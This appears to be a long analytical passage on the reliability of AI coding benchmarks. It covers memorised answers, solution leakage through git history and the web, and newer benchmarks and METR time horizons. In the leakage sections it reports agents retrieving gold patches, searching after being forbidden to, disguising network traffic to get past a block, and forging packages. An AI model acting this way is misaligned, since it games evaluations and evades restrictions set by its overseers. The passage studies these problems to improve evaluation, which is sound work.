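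Renaming had the largest effect, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points. But remembered answers may not explain the whole drop, because good names help even programmers who have never seen the project, and calling a database query a ledger is misleading. In the file-picking experiments by Chen, Lao and colleagues, plausible names from unrelated projects lowered accuracy by about 21 points, even though the model could still see part of the code.

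To test whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, Chen, Yang and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 19 with the disguise and 19 without it, which suggests that the drop on Verified came from lost familiarity. The test is weak, though, because the same proportional drop would have left 14 or 15 tasks resolved, and random variation could mask a difference that small.

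The drops of 6 to 14 points therefore measure the effect of contamination only roughly. Misleading names may have caused part of the drops, but the drops also exclude anything a model could still recall after the changes, since it may recognize a bug from its description. Neither this study nor Wu and colleagues' suggests that contamination could explain most of a strong agent's score.

### What developers report about memorization

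OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-bench Pro before recommending it in February 2026. It found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. This may be partly because Pro's reference solutions are longer. A model is much less likely to recite a hundred lines than a two-line fix, though it could still remember the one function name that a test requires.

The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Better models and growing exposure to the tasks could both have contributed. Ganhotra points out that by April 2026, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 had a note next to the model's Pro score that read "labs have noted evidence of memorization".

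*Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a footnote from Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 4.7, published the same month. Anthropic wrote that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems for signs of memorization, and that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 remained after it excluded them.

This is useful evidence that Opus 4.7 was a better coder than its predecessor. It is weak evidence of either model's true score, because memory could add ten points to both scores without changing the gap between them. Anthropic published neither the flagged problems nor the scores without them.

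The footnote also doesn't help anyone compare Opus 4.7, which scored 64.3% on Pro, with GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6%. GPT-5.5 may have remembered answers too, and without the filtered scores nobody can tell whether removing remembered answers would shrink the gap or widen it. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* therefore goes too far in arguing that the lead isn't real.

Filtered scores would also depend on how the screen works. A screen that flags patches resembling the gold patch would catch many simple bugs with only one obvious fix, and removing those would make the remaining benchmark harder. Publishing the flagged tasks would let others check for this.

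### Benchmarks with fresh tasks

A fix written after a model's training ended can't be in its training data. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) and *SWE-rebench* (2025) both describe benchmarks that keep adding recent issues. Both benchmarks automate setting up old projects so that their tests run, which used to take a lot of human work. SWE-rebench also runs every model in the same simple scaffold. Each batch of tasks can still enter the training data of later models.

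Scores on SWE-rebench vary considerably between batches of tasks. AI-Radar lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 51.7% on the 48 tasks from January 2026. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* shows the same model leading the February results with 65.3% on 57 tasks, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4% and GLM-5 with 62.8%.

Contamination can't explain a 13.6-point rise by the same model on fresh tasks. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of 6 to 7 points, so chance may explain much of the rise. The setup also changed. According to AI Productivity, the February update replaced an 80-step limit with a 128,000-token limit on the history and removed worked examples from the prompt.

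AI Productivity notes that several models score around 80% on Verified but are almost six points apart on SWE-rebench, and suggests that the gap shows how some of them got their Verified scores. But six points on 57 tasks is only three or four tasks, too few to support that conclusion.

In one case, two models ranked in the same order on fresh tasks as on Verified. SWE-rebench's notes on its December 2025 results put Gemini 3 Flash at 57.6%, just above the larger Gemini 3 Pro at 56.5%, as in Google's own Verified results. Gemini 3 Flash is the model that recited a gold patch from a task ID, so it had clearly seen at least one answer, but its small lead also appeared on tasks where memory of the answer couldn't help.

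A lower score on a newer benchmark may not be due to contamination alone, though it is often read that way, because the tasks differ in other ways too. People checked the Verified tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests, whereas an automated process produces many of the newer ones. The newer tasks may also involve less familiar projects and larger fixes. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* presents its low scores as a sign of how well models generalize, but it also reports that agents did especially badly on large codebases and on fixes that span several files, which are hard with or without contamination.

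GPT-5.4-mini's results show how these causes combine. With mini-SWE-agent, it resolved 46.8% of Verified and 17.3% of the 110 fresh tasks, a gap of 29.5 points. Disguising the projects lowered its Verified score to 35.6% but left its score on the fresh tasks unchanged, narrowing the gap to 18.3 points. If the disguise removed most of memory's benefit, well over half of the original gap came from differences between the tasks. A cleaner comparison would use old and new issues from the same projects, of similar difficulty and with equally well-checked tests.

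## Answers found during the run

An agent may be able to look up a fix while it works, even if the fix was kept out of the model's training data. Researchers call this solution leakage. It was not a problem when models wrote their patches in a single response, because they could read only the prompt. Now an agent with a command line can search the whole machine and, if the network is open, the web.

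### How the fix comes within reach

Git, the program that manages these repositories, keeps a project's commits unless someone clears them out. Resetting the folder to an old commit changes the visible files but leaves the later commits in storage. A benchmark maker who copies a project from GitHub and resets it to the date of the issue may therefore include the gold patch by accident.

The machine may also have a later version of the software installed. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain describes a task based on a 2019 issue in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the system's own copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded the issue had already been solved and started looking for the solution.

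An agent with open network access can usually find the original pull request with a short search. One agent in Cursor's runs found a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the gold patch.

### Accident, search and memory

The jq agent came across its first clue by accident and then searched on purpose. Researchers disagree about what counts as honest work. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts listing a project's full history as honest, even if later commits appear, because engineers do this routinely. Gui also accepts fixes that the model remembers from training, since it had that knowledge before the run. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, count both as shortcuts if the agent acts on what it remembers. The two papers' rates are therefore not comparable.

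A model may also search for a fix because it recalls that one exists. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash had to fix a bug in one of FFmpeg's video decoders and recalled that the project had already fixed it. It tried to download the current code, then checked whether the repository contained later commits. Both attempts failed, and it worked out a fix from the code it had.

### The flaw in Verified

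In September 2025, an issue on SWE-bench's repository reported that agents were reading future commits in Verified's task environments. In one run on the testing tool pytest, the agent noted that later versions had fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix.

Members of the SWE-bench team responded on Hacker News. Their code to remove the later history had missed some of it. They said that only recent models seemed to exploit this, and they released new environments without the relevant commits. Jain notes that the team did further cleanup in early 2026.

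One team member said the flaw had affected "a tiny fraction" of agents and runs. Another participant pointed out that the team's statement was based on a quick preliminary search and that the team had no automatic way to check old trajectories.

Two months later, SWE-bench (2025) published a partial check that measured how often submitted patches contained the whole gold patch, ignoring comments. The average was 6.7% on Verified, and no submission exceeded 13% except Honeycomb, at 78.7%. Honeycomb's file contained 2,236 patches instead of 500, apparently by mistake, and its rate on the 500 Verified tasks was 3.2%. The maintainers planned to question any later submission above 20%.

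This makes large-scale word-for-word copying unlikely in those submissions. The check would miss an agent that read the fix and wrote its own version, and it would flag honest agents on bugs with one obvious two-line repair.

### What retrieved answers added on Pro

SWE-bench Pro had the same flaw. According to VentureBeat, a May 2026 audit by Datacurve found that Pro's environments included each project's full history, which contained the solution. The web was a bigger source of answers.

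Cursor had a model review 731 trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, one for each public Pro task. Cursor did not show the reviewing model which runs had passed. According to the review, the agent retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file online, and in 9% it took the fix from the stored history.

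Cursor then repeated the runs with the history removed and the network restricted. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, but it reported the largest drop for its own model, which makes the result more credible.

Opus 4.8 could probably have solved many of the tasks behind the 63% figure without retrieving the fix. Those tasks accounted for about 55 points of its score, but it lost only 14 points when Cursor blocked access to the answers. If the whole drop came from those tasks, the model could solve about three-quarters of them by itself. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub for another leading model, it still solved two-thirds of the tasks where it had copied the fix.

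Leaks can also change rankings. Cursor tested 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Without open access, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last, while Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting rose from 15th to eighth.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often, though the GPT models showed smaller gaps. The setup also affects how often models do this. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, a newer model, contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs on their repaired version of Pro, even with the network open. Gui saw no deliberate searching by Opus 4.8 on 20 hard tasks, where agents had no network access and could read the code but not change it. Gui takes this as a sign that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor's results for the same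 model contradict that.

### Why Artificial Analysis replaced Pro

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, launched its Coding Agent Index in May 2026 with a subset of hard Pro tasks. The next month, it replaced them with DeepSWE, Datacurve's set of 113 tasks. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* doesn't give a reason. According to AI Engineer (2026), a summary of a talk by a Datacurve engineer, DeepSWE's appeal is that Datacurve wrote new tasks instead of taking them from old pull requests, so there are fewer answers for agents to find.

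Ludwig and colleagues tested three open-weight models on both kinds of task. With network access, the agents tried to find or recall answers in 61% to 90% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual and 56% to 89% on DeepSWE. They solved the task with the help of such an answer in 36% to 72% of runs on Multilingual but only 3% to 8% on DeepSWE, where the new tasks made the searches much less useful.

### Closing off the history and the web

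Removing future commits seems to have the fewest drawbacks. Epoch AI deletes everything later than the issue and keeps the rest, so an agent can still find out when and why someone wrote a line. Cursor and CAIS hide the entire history by giving the agent a repository with a single commit. This is simpler to get right, but it removes information that engineers use to understand bugs.

Testers differ in how much of the web they block. CAIS blocks GitHub's addresses and warns that more capable models may find other routes. Cursor blocks everything except a list of sites that supply software packages. This lets agents install what they need, but a package site may also offer a later release of the project that contains the fix. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model. In one of their runs, Gemini disguised a request for a package as traffic to the model, and the system blocked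 it.

Blocking the network led some agents to forge packages they could not download. Dan and colleagues found such forgeries by Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling. The patches passed on the machine where the agent had worked but failed in a fresh copy of the environment, because the forged files were not part of the patch. Dan and colleagues therefore grade every patch in a fresh copy. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% with this grading and the network blocked, so its score didn't depend on looking up fixes during the run, though the model may have remembered some.

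SWE-Master, the open-source agent by Song and colleagues, disables commands that could reveal the fix. This takes little effort, but the same commands have legitimate uses. An agent with a full command line may also have other ways to read the files that contain the fix, so deleting the fix is safer.

### Telling agents to work independently

Ludwig and colleagues also tried telling agents to write an original solution and warning them that their work would be discarded if they looked for or recalled the existing one. These are the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the researchers had already removed future commits.

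| Model | Measure | Network open | Network blocked | Open, with instruction | Blocked, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Resolved | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| | Tried a shortcut | 60.7% | 58.7% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Resolved | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| | Tried a shortcut | 84.7% | 83.3% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Resolved | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |
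| | Tried a shortcut | 90.1% | 91.0% | 13.8% | 13.2% |

Blocking the network lowered scores by 9 to 13 points but hardly changed how often agents tried a shortcut. Agents relied more on memory, and the share of runs in which memory helped rose from 13–21% to 23–34%. The instruction lowered scores by about as much as blocking the network, even when the network stayed open.

The instruction may have worked less well than the table suggests. Three models judged the trajectories by majority vote, and two of the researchers checked 400 of Qwen's runs by hand. In the 100 runs with the instruction and an open network, the researchers found 33 attempts, 13 of which the judges missed. Without the instruction, they found 91 attempts, and the judges missed none. The researchers prioritized tasks whose results differed between setups, so 33% is not a fair estimate for the whole benchmark. But the missed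 attempts suggest that the judges overlook more when agents have been told not to make them, perhaps because the agents write less openly about them.

### Reviewing trajectories as part of the grade

When Artificial Analysis grades Terminal-Bench, a model now reviews every passing trajectory and gives a score of zero if the agent obtained the answer from outside. The reviewer's instructions include the rule "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." Agents may read documentation and install packages, and a search that finds nothing is also allowed if the agent then works out the answer itself.

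Another benchmark, Cognition's FrontierCode, first uses a program to scan the trajectory for predefined signs of copying. An attempt automatically gets a zero for some signs, such as opening the original pull request, while a model decides the cases with weaker signs. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* publishes the share of attempts that would have passed but received a zero for copying.

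A review can show that an agent retrieved the answer, but not whether the agent could have solved the task without it. In Cursor's tests on Pro, Opus 4.8 scored 87% with open access and 73% without it. If Cursor had kept the open-access runs and counted each success that used a retrieved fix as a failure, the score would have been about 32%. That would be a reasonable penalty for breaking a rule, but a poor estimate of how well the model repairs software.

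### Whether longer runs find more answers

Each extra turn gives an agent another chance to search for the answer. If an agent had a 1% chance of starting a search on each turn, 18% of 20-turn runs and 63% of 100-turn runs would include one. The chance probably varies during a run, though, because Gui found that agents usually made an honest attempt first and started searching when it stalled. Gui also found that harder tasks tended to draw searches from more models, so long runs would contain more searching partly because their tasks are harder.

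None of these studies reports how often agents retrieved answers by number of turns. The closest evidence is Cursor's comparison of effort settings, which control how much a model reasons. The table shows how many points each model lost on SWE-bench Multilingual when Cursor blocked access to the answers.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Medium | 1.6 | 4.0 |
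| High | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Extra high | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| Maximum | 4.3 | 9.1 |

The losses were largest at the two highest reasoning settings, but they did not rise steadily, and more reasoning doesn't always mean more turns. Jain also mentions that agents tried to find answers more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping. Both results suggest that more persistent agents search for answers more.

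Finding the answer can also make a run shorter. An agent that finds the fix on turn 10 may submit it on turn 15, and the run then counts as a quick success. Where agents can find the answer, this could explain part of the usual link between short runs and success.

### Cheating or ordinary engineering

Several people in the Hacker News discussion defended the agents. Engineers read a project's history and check whether someone has already fixed a bug, and one commenter said that using an existing fix would be the smart choice. The standard instructions in Ludwig and colleagues' tests neither allowed nor forbade looking for an existing fix, and an agent trying only to fix the user's bug has a good reason to look for one.

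Others replied that a real repository doesn't contain commits from the future. When a user reports a new bug, the agent has to write the fix itself. A SWE-bench score is supposed to predict how often it can do that. If the agent copied the fix, the result is little evidence of whether it could fix a new bug, even if the copying wasn't dishonest.

Jain doesn't want every benchmark to block the web, because some are meant to test how well agents use everything around a codebase. Such a benchmark could fairly reward an agent for finding an existing fix, as long as whoever publishes the score says this was allowed.

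Some of Ludwig and colleagues' agents tried to look for the answer even when the instructions forbade it and they had been warned that their work would be discarded. Such runs are evidence about whether an agent follows instructions, which a resolve rate doesn't measure.

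## Tests of longer coding sessions

An agent can spend 100 turns on a SWE-bench task and still be working on a single request. The issue never changes, nobody corrects the agent, and the run ends when it submits a patch. A developer who works with an agent for a week changes the requirements, rejects some of the results, and asks for features that depend on code the agent wrote days earlier. Newer benchmarks test parts of this kind of work, but they have their own problems, such as simulated users, grading by language models, and small or secret sets of tasks.

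### Three meanings of "long"

A coding task can be long because the agent takes many turns, because a person would need many hours, or because the user makes many requests. A task can be long in one of these ways but not the others. For instance, disguising the names in a project's code can make an agent take several times as many actions to reach the same patch. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A user may ask for 30 small changes in an afternoon, none of them long by itself.

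Most SWE-bench runs take many turns to complete a short task. Human reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a developer more than an hour, and every task consists of one request.

### A user who reveals the requirements gradually

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) turns 75 existing tasks into conversations. The team works at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro. They chose 25 tasks with many layers of requirements from each of three sources: Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas.

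A language model plays the user. It has the full task description but gives the agent only a brief overview at the start. The agent can message the user through a special tool. Each time it does, the simulated user receives a snapshot of the agent's changes and can search and read the files, but cannot edit code or run tests. It then points out what is wrong or adds a requirement, until it has shared all the requirements. When the agent submits its final code, the original tests and criteria determine the grade, whether or not the simulated user was satisfied.

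The researchers modeled this user on thousands of messages from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. The most common user type was the "Expert Nitpicker", who writes short, casual messages, cares about exact details, and keeps adding requirements. In one simulated conversation, the user wanted a networking library to carry several independent streams of data over one connection. After approving most of the plan, the user objected in turn to the configuration settings, the names of six counters, and the way to open a stream, then asked for a missing method.

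The table compares the conversations with the original tasks, where the agent gets all the requirements at once. The paper calls the conversations "multi-turn", where "turn" refers to a user message. Its "steps" are probably close to turns in the agent's loop.

| Model | Resolved, one full request | Resolved, conversation | Steps, one full request | Steps, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56 | 181 |
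| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 109 | 425 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 72 | 217 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 86 | 144 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | 54 | 175 |

Each conversation score combines two runs of the 75 tasks, one with Claude Opus 4.7 as the user and one with GPT-5.5. The other scores come from a single run. The drops of about 24 points for the two best models are too large to be due to chance, but Sonnet's drop of less than 3 points could easily be. Conversations also cost more, with the average price of a GPT-5.5 run rising from $2.78 to $9.84.

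When Opus 4.7 played the user, it sent most agents about seven messages per trial. GPT-5.5 revealed the requirements more slowly and sent most agents between 10 and 15. In one of the longest runs, the user sent 27 messages and ran 332 commands to inspect the code, while the agent took more than 1,000 steps.

### Why the conversations went worse

The number of messages doesn't seem to be the main reason for the lower scores. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user who simply explained the requirements when the agent asked. These conversations averaged fewer than four exchanges, yet Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored only 29.3%. With the nitpicking user, played by the same model as the neutral one, Opus 4.8 scored 22.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.3%. At least three-quarters of the drop from the single-request scores therefore occurred even with the neutral user.

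Changing the model that played the user also gave no sign that more messages lead to more failures. When GPT-5.5 replaced Opus 4.7 as the user, it sent Opus 4.8 far more messages, but Opus 4.8's score rose from 22.7% to 30.7%. Gemini's score also rose, while the other three models' scores stayed the same or fell by less than 3 points. These differences may be due to chance. Raghavendra and colleagues think GPT-5.5's closer inspection helped because it left agents with more complete requirements.

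The team had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs in code for a requirement the agent had understood. Another third were for requirements that the user had stated earlier and the agent never implemented. About 14% were for misunderstandings. Without the same labels for the single-request runs, it's hard to tell whether agents miss more requirements in a conversation than in a long written list.

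A further 12% of the labels marked requirements that the agent never received. Raghavendra and colleagues think these were probably caused by faults in the simulator, which would make the conversation scores too low. Kimi K2.6 may have caused some of them instead, because it usually submitted after the first correction, before the user could say more.

Slightly lower reliability on each requirement could also explain much of the drop, because a single missed requirement can fail the whole task. If a task has 12 requirements and the agent has an independent 94% chance of meeting each one, it would resolve 48% of such tasks. Lowering that chance to 90% would reduce the share to 28%.

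SWE-INTERACT corrects SWE-bench's assumption that the user writes down everything in advance, but its scores depend on how well a model imitates one type of user. Real users also edit code and run the program themselves, and they can settle for less than they first wanted.

### Building on the agent's own code

In a SWE-INTERACT conversation, an agent has to extend and repair its own earlier work. It saves its plan and each revision, so Raghavendra and colleagues could follow its progress. For each task, GPT-5.5 wrote a checklist, usually of 10 to 14 requirements, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how many of these the plan and each revision covered.

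Some models wrote plans that covered more than 80% of the requirements when given only a vague description. On one task about importing author records, GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. Almost every model did worse on its first implementation than on its plan, partly because the judge graded plans more leniently. Most recovered as the user gave feedback, and GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 eventually covered more than 90% of the requirements on average.

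Coverage therefore tended to improve from one revision to the next. A small minority of the failure labels were for cases where a new request broke something that had worked before. The researchers also found that the strongest models produced cleaner code through revision, while weaker ones reworked theirs more. However, about seven requests may be too few for bad design decisions to cause serious trouble. The checklist also measures whether the code appears to meet the requirements, not how easy it will be to change later.

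Other benchmarks test this with a fixed series of changes. Raghavendra and colleagues name SlopCodeBench, SWE-EVO, EvoCode-Bench and CodeClash, where agents have to preserve earlier behavior while working toward new goals. According to its subtitle, SlopCodeBench is about how coding agents "degrade over long-horizon iterative tasks". A fixed series gives every agent the same requests, whereas a simulated user responds differently to each agent. But a fixed series also means that agents don't have to find out what the user wants.

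If an agent's score falls over such a series, its earlier code may not be to blame, because the later requests may be harder. To check, evaluators could give the agent the same later request twice, once with its own code and once with a clean version that has the same features. If it did better with the clean version, the difference would measure the harm from its earlier decisions.

### Building a whole application

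On SWE-bench, an agent edits a program that already works. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead had agents build 30 business web applications from scratch, in areas such as finance, customer management and security. Most needed a user interface, a server, a database and a permissions system. The requirements averaged 4,363 lines per application, and the agent also received notes on details that ordinary descriptions leave unclear, such as what should happen when a user deletes something.

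The grader starts the finished application and runs a series of checks. The benchmark has 5,370 checks, and many depend on earlier ones. If the server won't start, for example, the grader skips the checks that need it instead of counting each as a separate failure. The score, which Ren and colleagues call pass@1, includes partial credit, so it is not the share of applications that work completely.

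Claude Opus 4.7 got the best score, 20.7%, in Claude Code. These are some of the results in OpenHands.

| Model | Score | Steps | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 36 | 1.4 million | 7 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | 84 | 4.1 million | 13 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.1% | 102 | 12.1 million | 30 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.0% | 223 | 9.8 million | 84 minutes |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.8% | 279 | 24.4 million | 56 minutes |

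MiniMax M2.7 took almost eight times as many steps as GPT-5.4 and scored slightly lower. Ren and colleagues think GPT-5.4 stopped before it had properly tested the system, while MiniMax wasted many steps on repeated debugging and local patches. Because the models differ, the comparison can't show how GPT-5.4 would have done with 279 steps, or whether MiniMax's later steps helped.

The researchers then examined 480 parts of the applications that two agents had built. In 63.5% of cases the software never ran stably, and in another 32.1% it was accessible but structurally incomplete. Only 3.8% got far enough for the detailed business rules to become the main problem. The agents mostly failed at basic steps, such as installing components and connecting the server to the database, so anything that depended on those steps could not work either.

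SaaSBench covers work that SWE-bench leaves out almost entirely, but it has only 30 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same developer as the top-scoring model, judges what ordinary code can't check, such as whether a page's layout is reasonable. Three of the researchers have ties to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, though Qwen 3.6 Plus came last in both scaffolds. The tested models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may score much higher.

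### Shorter requests and stricter graders

SWE-bench Pro avoids some unfair tests by stating requirements in great detail, which makes its tasks less like real requests. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* illustrates this with a request to add Google Books as a source of book data in Open Library. Pro's description of the task is 6,008 characters long and refers to about 39 elements of the code, while Snorkel's is 639 characters long and refers to none.

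An agent that gets the shorter message may choose any names and structure, so a fixed set of tests would reject many good solutions. Snorkel therefore has another agent write tests to fit each submission, following instructions from experts. This reduces the problem of narrow tests, but two submissions for the same task may face different tests, and a mistake by the testing agent can change the result. Snorkel calls a solution "tasteful" if it passes its tests and also meets standards for size and for following the project's practices. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in mid-2026, at 24.0%.

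Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in late October, also leaves more for the agent to work out. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in FrontierCode 1.1. The score is a weighted total of many criteria, but a solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero.

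Some criteria test thoroughness. If the request reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. SWE-bench often passes patches that fix only the reported one. A critic could call the new criterion a wide test because the request never mentions the second bug, but Cognition argues that an agent can reasonably infer the requirement from the request and the existing code. Developers have to judge what an agent can reasonably infer, and their judgments can differ. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had merged.

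Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. On a set of 100 tasks, a lead of 2.7 points could easily be due to chance, but the gap between second and third place is more convincing. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and has an interest in a benchmark that rewards what its customers want. But the new version doesn't benefit its own model, SWE-2, which fell from 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 to 23.9%, and from third place to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compares.

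Remembered or copied answers may also help less on FrontierCode than on SWE-bench. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, partly because audits found errors in the original code. An agent that reproduced the original could therefore fall short. FrontierCode's tasks are large, but the agent works from a single prompt, so they don't test a long conversation.

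### Code from private companies

Most of these benchmarks use public projects that models may have seen in training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) instead uses production code licensed from companies, including code for a financial service and an event-planning app with more than 200,000 users.

In one task, invoices are going out without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, others need a quote from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and others collect nothing. Some customers are exempt regardless of the business. The agent must work out from the code which rule applies to whom, connect to the right version of the tax service, and report each sale to it after payment. The one-paragraph request describes the intended result but doesn't name the files to change.

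Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and scaffold eight times on each of ten tasks, for a total of 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8%, GPT-6 Astra 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%, although it resolves 96.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for this gap to show how much of Sol's Verified score comes from familiar code.

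Ten tasks is also a very small sample. If Fable 5.1 had the same chance of success on every task, its score would have a standard error of about 5 points. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the standard error would be about 15 points, and more runs on the same tasks would not reduce it. The 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is a difference of four runs out of 80.

Keeping the code private makes it much less likely that a model has seen the answers. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the tests, which matters because independent checks of SWE-bench found many flaws its makers had missed. A firm that licenses private code to build benchmarks also has an interest in showing that such code is harder for AI than public code.

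### Success against human working time

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to attempt its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

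If h is the 50% horizon, the curve for a task that takes a person time t has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% imply that b is about 1. With the same b, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

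The latest measurement is METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

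A time horizon of a week describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, and doesn't mean that an agent can work reliably by itself for a week. The agent may finish the task much faster. The people METR times are new to the task, so someone who knows the code well might also need far less time. The standard tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and no user changes the requirements halfway through.

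GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it has a 50% chance of solving tasks that take a person that long, but its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, another third on none, and the rest on some.

### How precise the horizons are

Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain. Before the November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human completion times for long tasks are also more often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The update added much longer tasks, which should help, but tasks that take a person a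 week or more are expensive to time.

Errors in the measurements of how long tasks take people can shift every model's time horizon at once. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried and failed would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon.

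Equal multiples of human time don't always mean equal increases in difficulty for AI, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

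SWE-bench's difficulty labels are reviewers' estimates. METR improves on this by timing people on most of its tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that only about 15% of its tasks were public. Leaving those out barely changed most models' time horizons but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. METR traced the drop to Opus 4.6's high scores on the public tasks, which seemed legitimate, so a few tasks can strongly affect a result even without leaked answers.

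### Work that is harder to score

METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on millions of coding problems with automatic tests, but training is much harder when success depends on an expert's opinion.

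Figures from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI with horizons that others have extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated horizon for September is 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

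These ratios exaggerate the gap, because they compare the best models anywhere with those the two companies measured. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which are still very large. The 26.7-hour figure also comes from converting scores on a broader index of AI capability into time horizons, not from a METR measurement. Finally, METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, while some requests at work may be impossible for anyone to complete, an objection Naam discusses.
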